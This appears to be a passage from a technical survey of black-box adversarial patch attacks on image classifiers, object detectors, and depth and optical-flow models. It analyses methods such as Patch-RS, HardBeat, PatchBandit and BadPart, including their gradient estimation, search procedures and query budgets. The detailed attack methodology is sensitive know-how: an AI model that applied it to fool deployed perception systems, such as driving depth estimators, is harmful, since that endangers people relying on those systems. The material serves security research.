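Croce and colleagues also made universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels, which had to make the classifier predict a chosen class when placed at random positions in new images. On VGG, Patch-RS succeeded 70.8 percent of the time and the adapted Square Attack 72.9 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. The better of two gradient estimation methods reached 45.8 percent. Patches made with exact gradients on ResNet succeeded at most 3.3 percent of the time when transferred to VGG, which is a strong reason to query the target model.

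The universal attack had a budget of 100,000 queries, but it's unclear how many images that allowed. Croce and colleagues define a query as one evaluation of the objective, which for universal patches averages over 30 images. If they applied that definition literally, the search submitted up to 3 million images.

Random search is easy to adapt to depth and flow, because an attacker only has to replace the margin with a measure of how much the predicted depth or flow has changed. The universal patch has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 adjustable colour values and BadPart's smallest patch has 9,747, so they are closer in scale than the usual comparison with 32 × 32 images suggests.

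### Universal patches and the effect of covering the image

Gradient estimation did poorly in these tests, but researchers have continued to use it for patches. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) used it to make universal patches that lower a classifier's accuracy without aiming for a particular class. Their patch reduced ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.02 to 34.21 percent.

The same patch reduced the accuracy of two other classifiers, VGG16 and MobileNet, to 34.22 and 34.21 percent. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the patch transfers. But it's surprising that it affected three different networks almost equally, given how poorly patches transferred in Croce and colleagues' tests. The goals differ, though. A patch can cause wrong labels just by hiding part of an object, while producing a chosen class requires a more specific pattern. So some of the accuracy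 loss may come from covering the object rather than from the patch's pattern. BadPart separates these two effects by comparing its patch with a plain black one.

### Genetic search

The random search described above improves a single patch. A genetic search keeps a group of candidates, combines pairs of them, adds random changes and retains the best results. Croce and colleagues cite GenAttack, from 2019, as an example of this approach on image classifiers.

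Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, tested a genetic search for universal patches against classifiers that return only a label. They used CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 images in ten classes. Each patch had to make the classifier label images of one class as another, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 pairs. With 50,000 queries per pair, the genetic search reached a success rate above 50 percent for 4 pairs and above 90 percent for none.

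Each round of a genetic search uses many queries to test new candidate patches, many of which turn out to be poor. Depth and flow outputs would make the candidates easier to rank, since two patches rarely produce exactly the same error, but the attacker would still have to use queries to test the poor ones.

### Estimating a direction from labels alone

Labels also cause a problem for methods that improve a single patch. If a patch already changes the labels of 30 out of 100 images, these methods can't detect that an adjustment brings the other 70 closer to changing unless at least one of those labels changes.

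Tao and colleagues designed an attack called HardBeat for this situation. It first tries random positions and extreme colours, then keeps the best position fixed. Next, it estimates a gradient by adding small random changes to the patch and recording +1 if an image gets the chosen label and −1 if it doesn't. The patch is then moved towards the changes that produced the chosen label and away from the others.

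Different images can need opposite changes to the patch, which cancel out in a simple average. HardBeat therefore gives more weight to images on which the latest changes have done better than before, and less to images that already get the chosen label every time. It also stores earlier patches and sometimes returns to one that worked well, or starts from a blend of two good ones, instead of continuing from the latest.

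The standard patch was 7 × 7 pixels, or 4.79 percent of a 32 × 32 image. The attacker had 100 images and 50,000 queries for each CIFAR-10 pair. The table shows how many of the 90 pairs reached each success rate on a ResNet18 classifier. Tao and colleagues adapted HSJA, an earlier label-only attack, to patches. They also ran Sparse-RS without the scores it was designed to use.

| Method | Pairs above 50% success | Pairs above 90% success |
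|---|---|---|
| HardBeat | 25 | 7 |
| Sparse-RS, labels only | 9 | 3 |
| HSJA | 7 | 0 |
| Genetic search | 4 | 0 |

HardBeat was clearly the best of these, but its success rate was below 50 percent on most pairs. On some, it was close to zero because none of the random changes altered a label, so the search had no feedback to guide it. A white-box attack also had limited success on those pairs, which suggests they are harder to attack by any method.

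In another test, Tao and colleagues attacked digit classifiers they had trained on two commercial services. With 10 images and 240 queries, HardBeat's average success rate was 74 percent on each service. Each average covers ten of the 90 possible digit pairs, so the rate across all pairs could differ.

Label-only attacks have since become more efficient, at least for noise spread over a whole image. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to use fewer than 100 queries. They choose a better starting direction from the image's frequency content, which requires no queries, then keep neighbouring pixels together while refining it. They also tested the attack on segmentation. However, faintly changing every pixel of one image is a different problem from finding a small patch that works on many images.

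An attacker with a depth or flow map doesn't need HardBeat's +1 and −1 values, because the map shows how much each change helped. But a colour change that makes a patch look farther away in one street scene may make it look closer in another, so giving some images more weight could still be useful.

### Starting from an image of the target class

An attacker can also deal with uninformative labels by starting from something the classifier already associates with the target class. PatchAttack (2020) uses reinforcement learning to choose patches from a prepared collection of textures, instead of adjusting thousands of separate colour values.

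In Croce and colleagues' tests, PatchAttack succeeded on only 5 to 6 percent of images when targeting a chosen label. However, they allowed it one patch per image, while the original method can use several.

*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces DevoPatch, a label-only method that takes its starting patch from an image of the target class. If this patch is large enough, the classifier gives the target label from the start, and an evolutionary search can then look for a smaller patch that keeps that label. This avoids a search in which every random change leaves the original label in place.

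Starting from an image of the target class is less useful for universal patches, because pixels that change the label of one picture often fail to change the labels of many. Tao and colleagues adapted two label-only attacks that start this way, GRAPHITE and SparseEvo. On the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table above, GRAPHITE exceeded 50 percent success on one pair of classes and SparseEvo on none.

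Depth and flow models have no target class, so an attacker has no equivalent image to start from. The nearest substitute for depth might be a picture of distant scenery, but a flat picture of a far-off road doesn't guarantee a large depth estimate. A good starting image is also less necessary, because even a random patch changes the output measurably, which gives the search something to improve from the first query.

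### Searching for patches against detectors

A detector that returns confidence scores gives an attacker more information than one that returns only labels. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), Lapid and Sipper used these scores to search the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a latent vector) into a picture. The patches tend to look natural because the generator has learned from real images. The search also has far fewer values to adjust than a search over pixels, but it can only find patches that the generator can produce.

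MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that this universal attack used about 110,000 queries to lower the average precision of the detector Tiny-YOLOv3 by 43 points, to 23.2 percent. They contrast it with their own 2026 attack, PatchBandit, which creates a separate patch for each image and also sets its position and size.

PatchBandit divides the image into a grid of possible patch positions. It predicts how well each position will work from its texture, its closeness to and overlap with the object, and whether it touches the image border. It chooses a position by Thompson sampling, which balances reusing options that have worked with testing uncertain ones. The attack keeps a range of plausible weights for each of these features, draws one weight per feature at random, and takes the position that scores best with those weights. Each result then narrows the ranges.

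At the chosen position, PatchBandit tests several random variations of the patch and uses their scores to estimate a gradient. If the attack makes no progress for a set number of rounds, it enlarges the patch.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the confidence of the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. They call this strict suppression. A fall from 0.95 to 0.30 would not count. Of the three detectors they test, YOLOS is a transformer and the other two are convolutional networks.

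| Detector | Strict suppression | Median patch area | Median queries, as reported | Suppression with a fixed 160-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.32% | 49 or 1,079 | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.92% | 8 or 177 | 79.6% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.32% | 290 | 55.4% |

The areas are consistent with a 416 × 416 image, in which the median patch would be 120 pixels wide for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and 40 pixels wide for Faster R-CNN. The fixed patch covers 14.8 percent of the image. It succeeds less often than the growing one, but on YOLOv5 it needs 133 queries, compared with 1,079 for the growing patch.

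The paper's text and one of its tables give a median of 49 queries for YOLOv5, while another table gives 1,079. The 49 is probably the number of rounds. If each round takes 22 queries and there is one initial query, 49 rounds take 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 queries. The same formula converts Faster R-CNN's 8 to 177, and the fixed patch's 6 on YOLOv5 to 133. Both tables give 290 for YOLOS, which could be rounds or queries. If it is rounds, the number of queries would be 6,381.

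MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the lower number to claim that PatchBandit needs over 1,000 times fewer queries than Lapid and Sipper's attack. With 1,079 queries, it needs about 100 times fewer. Even then, the query counts aren't directly comparable, because PatchBandit needs a new search for every image, while a universal patch can be reused across images.

The 89.7 percent success rate for Faster R-CNN is less reliable than the other two rates. The paper reports a typical confidence drop of 0.075 for that detector, but it counts an attack as successful only if confidence drops by at least 0.25. Those two figures can't both be right if nearly 90 percent of the attacks succeeded.

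The features that guide PatchBandit's position search also seem to add little. A version without them, which chose positions by a simpler rule, suppressed 78.9 percent on YOLOv5, 89.6 percent on Faster R-CNN and 61.3 percent on YOLOS. Searching over positions may still help the attack.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch they had optimised for a bottle and photographed it in four conditions. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle a chair in one photograph and a television monitor in another. It still labelled two new bottles correctly, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place. These two results would not meet the strict rule used in the digital tests.

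An attacker could enlarge a patch gradually against a depth model in the same way, but would need a different rule for when to stop. PatchBandit stops when the object disappears from the detector's output. A depth model's output has no equivalent event, so the attacker would have to choose a target, such as an average error of 10 metres.

### Three tasks, three kinds of query

The tasks differ in ways that affect both the search and the meaning of its results.

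| | Classification | Object detection | Pixel-wise regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a query returns | One label, sometimes with a score for each class | Boxes with classes and confidence scores | A depth or flow value for every pixel |
| Success | Yes or no for each image | Yes or no for each object, once a threshold is set | Continuous |
| Can a class image serve as a start? | Yes, if the attacker wants a chosen class | Only for a chosen class, not for hiding an object | No |
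| Typical resolution in these attacks | 32 × 32 (HardBeat) or 224 × 224 (Patch-RS) | About 416 × 416 (PatchBandit) | 320 × 1024 for most models in BadPart |
| Universal or single-image | Both | Universal (Lapid and Sipper) or single-image (PatchBandit) | Universal in BadPart |

Patch-RS needed a median of 429 queries in its easier test on VGG, and Lapid and Sipper's search needed about 110,000, but these counts don't show which method is more efficient. A single-image attack on a classifier can stop at the first wrong label, so an easy image may take only a few queries. An attack on a depth model has no such stopping point, so its query count depends partly on when the researchers choose to stop.

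Universal attacks also spread their queries over many images. With 100 images, HardBeat's 50,000 queries allow only 500 patched versions of each. The number of adjustable values differs widely between attacks. HardBeat's 7 × 7 patch has 147 colour values and Patch-RS's 20 × 20 patch has 1,200, both far fewer than BadPart's smallest patch.

How much information each query returns also matters. A label from a ten-class model can take only ten values, whereas a depth map at 320 × 1024 has 327,680 entries. Most of those entries may barely change when a small patch is added, but a thousand depth queries can still guide a search much better than a thousand labels. A fair comparison has to use the same model, patch size and number of images, and count every image submitted. Cheng and colleagues took this approach in 2024, adapting existing black-box attacks and running them against the same depth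 and flow models as BadPart.

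## How a depth or flow map becomes an estimated gradient

BadPart reduces each depth or flow map to a single score, then uses changes in that score to estimate how to change the patch's colours. Cheng and colleagues pass this estimate to Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. The white-box attack they use for comparison also uses Adam, but with exact gradients.

### From a map to a score

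The patch p is a square of h × h pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1. Pasting it into an image x at position q gives a patched image x′. Pasting a plain black patch at the same position gives a reference image x′₀. For a model M and a set of n images, the attack looks for the patch p that achieves

max Mean(F(M(x′) − M(x′₀)))

The expression M(x′) − M(x′₀) is the difference between the model's two outputs at each pixel. F averages these differences over the n images to give one error map. Mean then averages the map into one score.

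For depth, F averages the signed differences. Suppose the patch covers two pixels and there are two images. With the black patch, the model predicts depths of 10 and 12 metres for these pixels in the first image and 8 and 9 metres in the second. With the optimised patch, it predicts 30 and 20 metres in the first image and 20 and 5 in the second. The differences are +20 and +8 in the first image and +12 and −4 in the second. Averaging over the images gives an error map of (16, 2), and averaging over the pixels gives a score of 9 metres.

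The differences keep their signs, so the attack rewards only patches that look farther away. A patch that looks closer than the black one gets a negative score. GenAttack, the genetic search that Cheng and colleagues adapted for comparison, scored −1.75 metres against the PlaneDepth model after 300,000 queries with an 80 × 80 patch. An attacker who wants a surface to look closer can reverse the sign of the objective, as the team did against Google's portrait service.

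The 2022 attack on a whole car minimised the average of 1/D², which gives most of the weight to nearby pixels. BadPart's depth objective weights every metre equally, so increasing a pixel's depth from 7 to 17 metres changes the objective as much as increasing it from 50 to 60.

For optical flow, F averages the end-point error between the two outputs. This error is a length and can't be negative, so changes in different images never cancel. If the patch shifts the flow by (4, 0) in one image and by (−4, 0) in another, the average is 4 pixels, whereas depth changes of +4 and −4 metres average to zero. A flow patch can therefore shift the flow in whichever direction is easiest for each image, while a depth patch has to shift the depth the same way in most images. The cosine objective that Ranjan's team used against flow networks instead rewarded flow in the wrong direction, regardless of its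 length.

The formula averages the error map over the whole image, but the published scores cover only the patch area. If the output changes only inside the patch, the two averages differ by a constant factor, about 50 for a patch that covers 2 percent of the image, and the search is the same with either one. The two averages can rank patches differently for a network such as FlowNetC, where a patch also changes the output far outside its own area.

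### The black patch as a reference

BadPart compares the model's output with its output for the same image with a black patch, which has a value at every pixel and needs no labels. Using the true depth instead would be awkward, because a patch pasted into an image file has none, and KITTI's measured distances are those of the road or car that the patch covers. The black-patch output requires one query per image, and the attacker can store the result, so BadPart's 100 training images and 5 validation images require 105 queries.

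Because both patches cover the same part of the scene, any difference between the two outputs comes from the pattern.

For depth, the reference has no influence on the search. When the attacker compares two candidate patches on the same image, the black-patch depth appears in both scores and cancels:

(D₁ − D₀) − (D₂ − D₀) = D₁ − D₂

The black-patch baseline therefore only sets the zero point of the score. If the black patch alone made the area look 10 metres closer than the original scene, a patch that restored the original estimate would score +10 metres. A reader can't tell from the score alone how much the estimate differs from the depth of the scene behind the patch.

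With flow, the reference doesn't cancel, because the length of a vector isn't a linear function. Suppose the model predicts (3, 0) for the black patch, where the true flow is zero. If a coloured patch changes the prediction to (0, 0), it scores 3 pixels, although the prediction is now correct. If it changes the prediction to (−3, 0), it scores 6, although the true error is still 3. The score differs from the true error by at most the model's error on the black patch, so the difference matters for scores of a few pixels but hardly at all for scores in the hundreds.

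### Testing random patterns

Each step of the search uses one training image, chosen at random. The attacker queries the model with the current patch to get its score, L(p). They then generate b random patterns δ₁ to δ_b, in which every entry is either +ε or −ε. Each pattern covers only a small square of the patch. The attacker adds one pattern at a time to the patch, queries the model, and records the change in the score:

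Δᵢ = L(p + δᵢ) − L(p)

A positive Δᵢ means the pattern strengthened the attack. In its simplest form, the estimated gradient is the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its Δᵢ, so patterns that weakened the attack are subtracted.

A case with only two colour values shows how this works. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1), so that raising the first value increases the score three times as fast as raising the second, and let ε be 0.1. The pattern (+0.1, +0.1) changes the score by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The pattern (+0.1, −0.1) changes it by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The weighted sum is

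0.4 × (0.1, 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.1, −0.1) = (0.06, 0.02)

which points in exactly the same direction as (3, 1). Two patterns are enough here because there are only two values and the patterns are at right angles to each other. With thousands of values and 20 patterns, the estimate is much rougher.

BadPart adjusts the scores before adding up the patterns, then rescales the sum so that the typical size of an entry is 1. A step on which the score barely changed therefore affects Adam's running averages as much as one on which it changed a lot.

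By default, b is 20 and ε starts at 0.1. In the published algorithm, each step takes 26 queries: 20 for the patterns, 1 for the current patch, and 5 to check the updated patch on the validation images.

Cheng and colleagues chose +ε and −ε as the entries of their test patterns because earlier research had found that the strongest adversarial noise mostly lies at the limits of the allowed range. That is a reason to expect these values in finished noise, but it doesn't explain why they make good test patterns. They help in estimating a gradient because they give every pattern the same length, so no pattern scores higher just because it is a larger change.

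### One value at a time, or all at once

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change a single colour value and see what happens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with image classifiers. ZOO stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means optimisation that uses only a function's values and not its gradient. For each colour value i, they query the model with the value slightly raised and again with it slightly lowered, and estimate the slope as

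[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

where heᵢ is a change of size h to value i alone. The classifier Inception-v3 takes images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so a full gradient requires 536,406 queries. An 80 × 80 patch has 19,200 values and would require 38,400 queries for each image.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by updating random batches of 128 values instead of the whole image. They also started with a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged it to fit the classifier's input, and switched to a finer noise image when progress slowed.

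Their h was 0.0001, which is too small for a service that accepts only ordinary image files. Such files usually store 256 levels per colour, so the smallest possible change is about 0.004. BadPart's initial ε of 0.1 is about 25 levels, but BadPart reduces ε by 2 percent whenever its work on a square fails to improve the best score. After about 160 reductions, ε is also smaller than one level, and the search then works as described only on a model that accepts unrounded values.

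Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates how to raise the average score of many random variations of an image x. They drew each pattern u from a normal distribution, tested x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small constant, and weighted u by the difference between the two scores.

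Each estimate took 50 queries, in 25 opposite pairs. On Inception-v3, the attack produced a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2 percent of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. That median is equivalent to 231 steps, and is less than 2.2 percent of the queries that *ZOO*'s formula needs for one full gradient. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper by Zarzecki and Arabas, still puts the saving over pixel-by-pixel estimation at two to three orders of magnitude.

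BadPart's estimator is close to NES, but it compares each pattern's score with the current patch's score instead of the opposite pattern's. This takes one query per pattern instead of two, but works less well when the score is curved. Near a peak, for instance, a pattern and its opposite may both lower the score. NES cancels this shared drop by subtracting one score from the other, while it remains in BadPart's estimate.

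BadPart's estimate is also related to *ZOO*'s. For each colour value, BadPart's weighted sum estimates a slope, which is the difference between the average score of all possible patterns that raise the value and the average score of all those that lower it, divided by 2ε. This holds for any size of ε. *ZOO* measures the same difference with every other value fixed, while BadPart varies the other values in the square at random.

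### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

Cheng and colleagues do not calculate how accurate their estimate is, and the derivation here is not from their paper. It covers the plain weighted average, before any adjustment of the scores. It assumes that the score is a smooth function of the patch and that ε is small enough for the score to be nearly linear over the range of the patterns.

Let d be the number of colour values, g the true gradient and δᵢ = εuᵢ, where every entry of uᵢ is +1 or −1. The change in the score is then Δᵢ ≈ ε(g · uᵢ), and the weighted average is

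ĝ = (1/b) Σ Δᵢδᵢ ≈ (ε²/b) Σ (g · uᵢ)uᵢ

For one pattern u, entry k of (g · u)u is

gₖuₖ² + Σ gⱼuⱼuₖ, summed over all j other than k

The first term is always gₖ, because uₖ² is 1. In the other terms, uⱼuₖ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so they average to zero. The expected value of ĝ is therefore ε²g, which points along the gradient.

Any single estimate still contains a lot of noise from terms that haven't averaged out. To see how much, scale g to length 1 and leave out the constant ε². The expected value of g · ĝ is then 1. The expected squared length of ĝ is

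d/b + (b − 1)/b = (b + d − 1)/b

The d/b comes from multiplying each pattern by itself, since uᵢ has squared length d. The (b − 1)/b comes from pairs of different patterns. Dividing the first expectation by the square root of the second gives the approximate cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient:

cos θ ≈ √(b / (b + d − 1))

An 80 × 80 colour patch has d = 19,200. With b = 20, the cosine is √(20/19,219), or about 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees.

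A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Shuyu Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the same result. It covers estimates made from random directions of equal length. When every direction is equally likely, the theorem's formula for the remaining error implies a squared cosine of q/(q + D − 1), where q is the number of directions and D is the number of dimensions.

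The cosine rises slowly as the attacker tests more patterns on the whole patch.

| Patterns tested (b) | Approximate cosine with the gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 6,400 | 0.50 |
| 19,200 | 0.71 |

Under the same assumptions, 19,200 queries that each change one colour value, plus one for the unchanged patch, would give the exact gradient. Random patterns don't do better with a small budget either, since testing 20 randomly chosen values one at a time also gives a typical cosine of √(20/19,200), or about 0.03.

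Cheng and colleagues say BadPart is more efficient than *ZOO* because it estimates the gradient for an area instead of for one pixel at a time. By this calculation, changing many values at once gives a stronger signal but not, in itself, a better direction. A pattern over the whole patch typically changes the score about 139 (√19,200) times as much as a change of the same size to one value. That matters if the model's output is rounded or noisy, because a tiny change may not show up. BadPart gets a better direction by reducing d, working on one small square at a time instead of on all 19,200 values.

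### Why a rough estimate can still work

A cosine of 0.03 is small, but it is about five times the 0.006 typical of a randomly chosen direction, which would also point away from the gradient half the time. The plain estimate doesn't point away from it as long as the score is nearly linear, because the estimate's dot product with the gradient is proportional to the sum of (g · uᵢ)², which can't be negative. A small enough step therefore raises the score on that training image, though it may lower it on others.

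The NES attack succeeded on nearly every image with an even rougher estimate. With 25 pairs and 268,203 values, the same formula gives a cosine of about 0.01. The attack's task was easier, though, because it only needed to push one image at a time over a threshold.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They attacked ImageNet photographs with a single step that used only the sign of each gradient entry. Setting a random 20 percent of the signs correctly and the rest at random was enough to make the classifier mislabel more than 60 percent of 1,000 images. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so roughly 60 percent of all the signs were correct. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the fully correct set of signs, well above BadPart's 0.03 for a whole patch. A search with rougher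 estimates has to compensate by taking many more steps.

Taking many steps helps most when the gradient changes slowly, because the errors in successive estimates partly cancel while the useful part adds up. *Prior Convictions* reports a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the true gradients at consecutive steps of an NES attack. BadPart may gain less from this because it picks a random training image at every step, moves from square to square, and uses Adam settings that give half of the weight to the newest estimate.

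*Prior Convictions* also proves that, when the attacker has far fewer queries than dimensions, NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, a classical method that is optimal if nothing is known about the gradient in advance. A better estimate from the same number of queries therefore requires some prior knowledge. The paper tests two kinds, the gradient from the previous step and the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients. Using both reduced the average number of queries for a successful attack on Inception-v3 from 1,735 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 22.2 to 4.6 percent.

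A third kind of prior knowledge is the gradient of a substitute model. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tilt their random directions towards it, by an amount that depends on how well it matches the target's gradient. If the match is good enough, the best choice under their formula is to use the substitute's gradient alone. For 19,200 values and 20 queries, a cosine similarity of only 0.045 between the two gradients is enough, so a substitute that agrees only slightly with the target would be more useful than the 20 queries.

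Some substitutes might not reach even that level, given how poorly patches transferred between some depth models in the 2022 tests. But a combined attack can measure how well a substitute's gradient matches the true one and ignore a bad substitute. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers that return only a label. It treats substitute gradients separately from random directions, because the cosine between a substitute gradient and the true gradient can vary widely between substitutes.

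Even an exact gradient leads only to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search on the same images with many random seeds. The runs ended with different noise patterns and scores, so the objective has many local peaks, at least for the two classifiers they tested. The striped disc did more damage to FlowNet2 than an optimised patch did, which suggests that the same is true of optical flow.

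### Adjusting the scores

BadPart rescales the score differences in two steps before using them as weights, because Cheng and colleagues found that the raw differences could be very small and that the positive and negative ones could be unbalanced. It first divides each positive difference by the largest positive one, and each negative difference by the size of the most negative one. It then divides each result by the number of differences with the same sign.

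If five patterns have scores of +0.4, +0.2, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.02, dividing the two positive scores by 0.4 gives 1 and 0.5, and then dividing by two gives 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing the three negative scores by 0.1 gives −1, −0.5 and −0.2, and then dividing by three gives −0.33, −0.17 and −0.07. The last two columns show each pattern's share of the total weight, ignoring signs.

| Raw score | After scaling | Final weight | Share before | Share after |
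|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 52% | 38% |
| +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 26% | 19% |
| −0.1 | −1 | −0.33 | 13% | 25% |
| −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.17 | 6% | 13% |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | −0.07 | 3% | 5% |

The negative patterns' combined share rises from 22 to 43 percent. The pattern that lowered the score by 0.1 now counts for more than the one that raised it by 0.2, whereas in the plain estimator it counts for half as much.

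The second step adapts an idea from HardBeat, the label-only attack by Tao and colleagues. Each result in HardBeat is either +1 or −1, and the attack subtracts the average from each. If 15 results are +1 and 5 are −1, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves +0.5 and −1.5, so each of the rarer results counts three times as much as each of the others. Dividing each result by the number of results with the same sign gives 1/15 and −1/5, which have the same ratio, so the two methods are equivalent for results of +1 and −1.

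They differ for scores that can take any value. Cheng and colleagues don't subtract the average because doing so could change a score's sign. If the last of the five scores were +0.05 instead of −0.02, the average would be +0.1, and subtracting it would turn the +0.05 into −0.05, so a pattern that had helped slightly would count as harmful.

In the linear case, subtracting the average score from each score leaves the expected direction of the gradient estimate unchanged and shortens the estimate only slightly. It also removes any amount that all the scores share, such as the common drop near a peak, which would otherwise add noise to the estimate.

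BadPart's adjustment can turn an accurate estimate into a less accurate one, as the case with two colour values shows. The pattern (−0.1, +0.1) is the exact opposite of (+0.1, −0.1), so it scores −0.2 instead of +0.2 and carries the same information. In the plain estimator, swapping one for the other makes no difference, and the result is still (0.06, 0.02). With the adjustment, the scores of +0.4 and −0.2 become +1 and −1, and the sum is

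1 × (0.1, 0.1) − 1 × (−0.1, 0.1) = (0.2, 0)

The estimate now ignores the second colour value and is about 18 degrees away from the gradient.

With 20 patterns and a nearly linear score, the adjustment should usually have little effect. About half of the scores will be positive, the largest positive and negative scores will be similar in size, and the adjustment will multiply every score by roughly the same factor. The adjustment matters when the scores are lopsided. If 19 patterns lower the score and one raises it by a tiny amount, that one pattern gets a weight of 1, and each of the others gets at most 1/19. This is useful if the improvement is real, since helpful patterns may be rare near a peak, but if the improvement is only rounding error, the search gives its largest weight to noise.

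Only experiments can therefore justify the adjustment. In Cheng's component tests, it helped against Monodepth2 but gave mixed results against FlowNet2.

### How many patterns to test

A larger b gives a better estimate at each step but leaves fewer steps for the same number of queries. Cheng and colleagues tested values from 1 to 30 on Monodepth2 and FlowNet2 and tracked the error as the number of queries grew. With b = 1, inaccurate estimates made the attack weaker. With b = 30, each step used so many queries that the attack became less efficient. They found 20 to be a good balance and made it the default.

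With b = 1, the method hardly estimates a gradient, because the adjustment turns the single score into +1 or −1 regardless of its size. The estimate is then the random pattern itself if the pattern helped, or its negative if it did harm.

A rough calculation shows why a middle value of b can work best. When b is much smaller than d, the cosine grows approximately with √b. If every step has the same length, the improvement per step also grows approximately with √b. Each step takes b + 6 queries, including one for the current patch and five for validation. The improvement per query is then proportional to √b/(b + 6), which is 0.14 for b = 1, 0.20 for b = 6, 0.17 for b = 20 and 0.15 for b = 30.

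This puts 20 ahead of both 1 and 30, as in the experiment, but it also suggests that a smaller value might do better still. The calculation probably favours small values too much, because it leaves out the harm that random movement does when the score is curved, and most of each step is random movement when the estimate is poor. The best value also depends on the number of validation queries. The more of them each step requires, the more patterns it makes sense to test per step. An attacker using a different validation set, or attacking a model with noisier output, would have little reason to expect 20 to remain the best choice.

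## Where the search looks: squares and error-guided sampling

BadPart adjusts one small square of the patch at a time. It estimates the gradient for that square's colours, changes them, and then moves to another square. An outer loop determines each square's position and size, and how long the search stays there.

### The outer loop

The attacker starts by filling the patch with vertical stripes in random colours. The red, green and blue values of each stripe are either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible colours. The attacker pastes this patch into the five validation images and records its score as the best so far. The search then repeats these steps:

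1. The attacker uses the model's outputs for the five validation images to make an error map, which shows how far the current patch has shifted the prediction at each pixel.
2. They choose a square inside the patch. The first 100 squares go to uniformly random positions, and later ones depend on the error map.
3. They pick one of the 100 training images at random, estimate the gradient for the square on that image, and use Adam to change the square's colours.
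4. They score the new patch on the validation images. If it sets a new record, they repeat step 3 on the same square with another random training image. Otherwise they leave the square.
5. If the square produced no record at all, they reduce ε, the size of the test patterns, by 2 percent. They then return to step 1.

The attacker leaves a square after T₁ steps in a row without a record, and shrinks ε after T₂ squares in a row without one. Both thresholds are 1 by default.

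BadPart therefore takes the direction of each step from one image and measures progress on five. It keeps the same five validation images throughout, whereas the universal version of Patch-RS, by Croce and colleagues, replaces its batch of 30 images every 10,000 queries. Testing on 100 new scenes shows whether the finished BadPart patch generalises, but quirks of the five validation scenes can still influence the search.

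### What the stripes do

The stripes come from Square Attack, but they may particularly affect optical flow models, since fine vertical stripes alone caused large errors in FlowNetC. Cheng and colleagues report no test with a different starting pattern, so it's unclear how much the stripes contribute to BadPart's large errors on FlowNetC.

The stripes also complicate the first gradient estimates. Every colour value starts at 0 or 1, the ends of the allowed range. If the attacker's software clips values to that range before submitting an image, as an ordinary image file requires, a value of 1 stays at 1 when a pattern adds 0.1 but falls to 0.9 when a pattern subtracts 0.1. About half of the entries in each pattern then have no effect.

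If the score is nearly linear, this halves the useful signal and adds the same amount to every pattern's score. That shared amount can make most scores positive or most negative. It may be one source of the imbalance that BadPart's score adjustment is meant to correct, although Cheng and colleagues don't mention it.

### Failed steps stay in the patch

The published pseudocode never restores the old colours after a step lowers the score, and it returns the last patch, which may not be the best one. The attacker uses the validation images to decide when to leave a square, when to shrink ε and where to place the next square, but never to reject a change. Patch-RS, by contrast, keeps a change only if it improves the objective.

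Keeping failed steps can help the search move away from a local peak, but it also lets the patch get worse over successive steps. An attacker could limit this by saving a copy of the best patch, which would take no extra queries. The main results list each method's maximum score during its run, so a few bad steps at the end would not lower BadPart's published figures.

### Counting the queries

The figure of 26 queries per step comes from the pseudocode and doesn't include any queries for the error map at the start of each square. The map needs no new queries if the attacker stored the outputs from the last validation. Otherwise, each square takes 5 more.

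The paper doesn't explain how it counts queries. At 26 queries per step, a budget of 300,000 allows 11,538 steps. If the count excludes the five validation queries, each step takes 21 and the same budget allows 14,285 steps. The count is also ambiguous for optical flow, because each query submits two frames. If the paper counts each pair as one query, 300,000 queries means 600,000 images.

Some of the longer runs are hard to reconcile with 26 queries per step. The main experiments allow up to a million queries, or 38,461 steps at that rate. But the settings also limit the search to 10,000 squares, and with T₁ at 1, the attacker leaves a square after the first step that fails to set a new record. At most 10,000 steps can therefore fail, so a run that used the full million queries would have to set a new record in about three-quarters of its steps.

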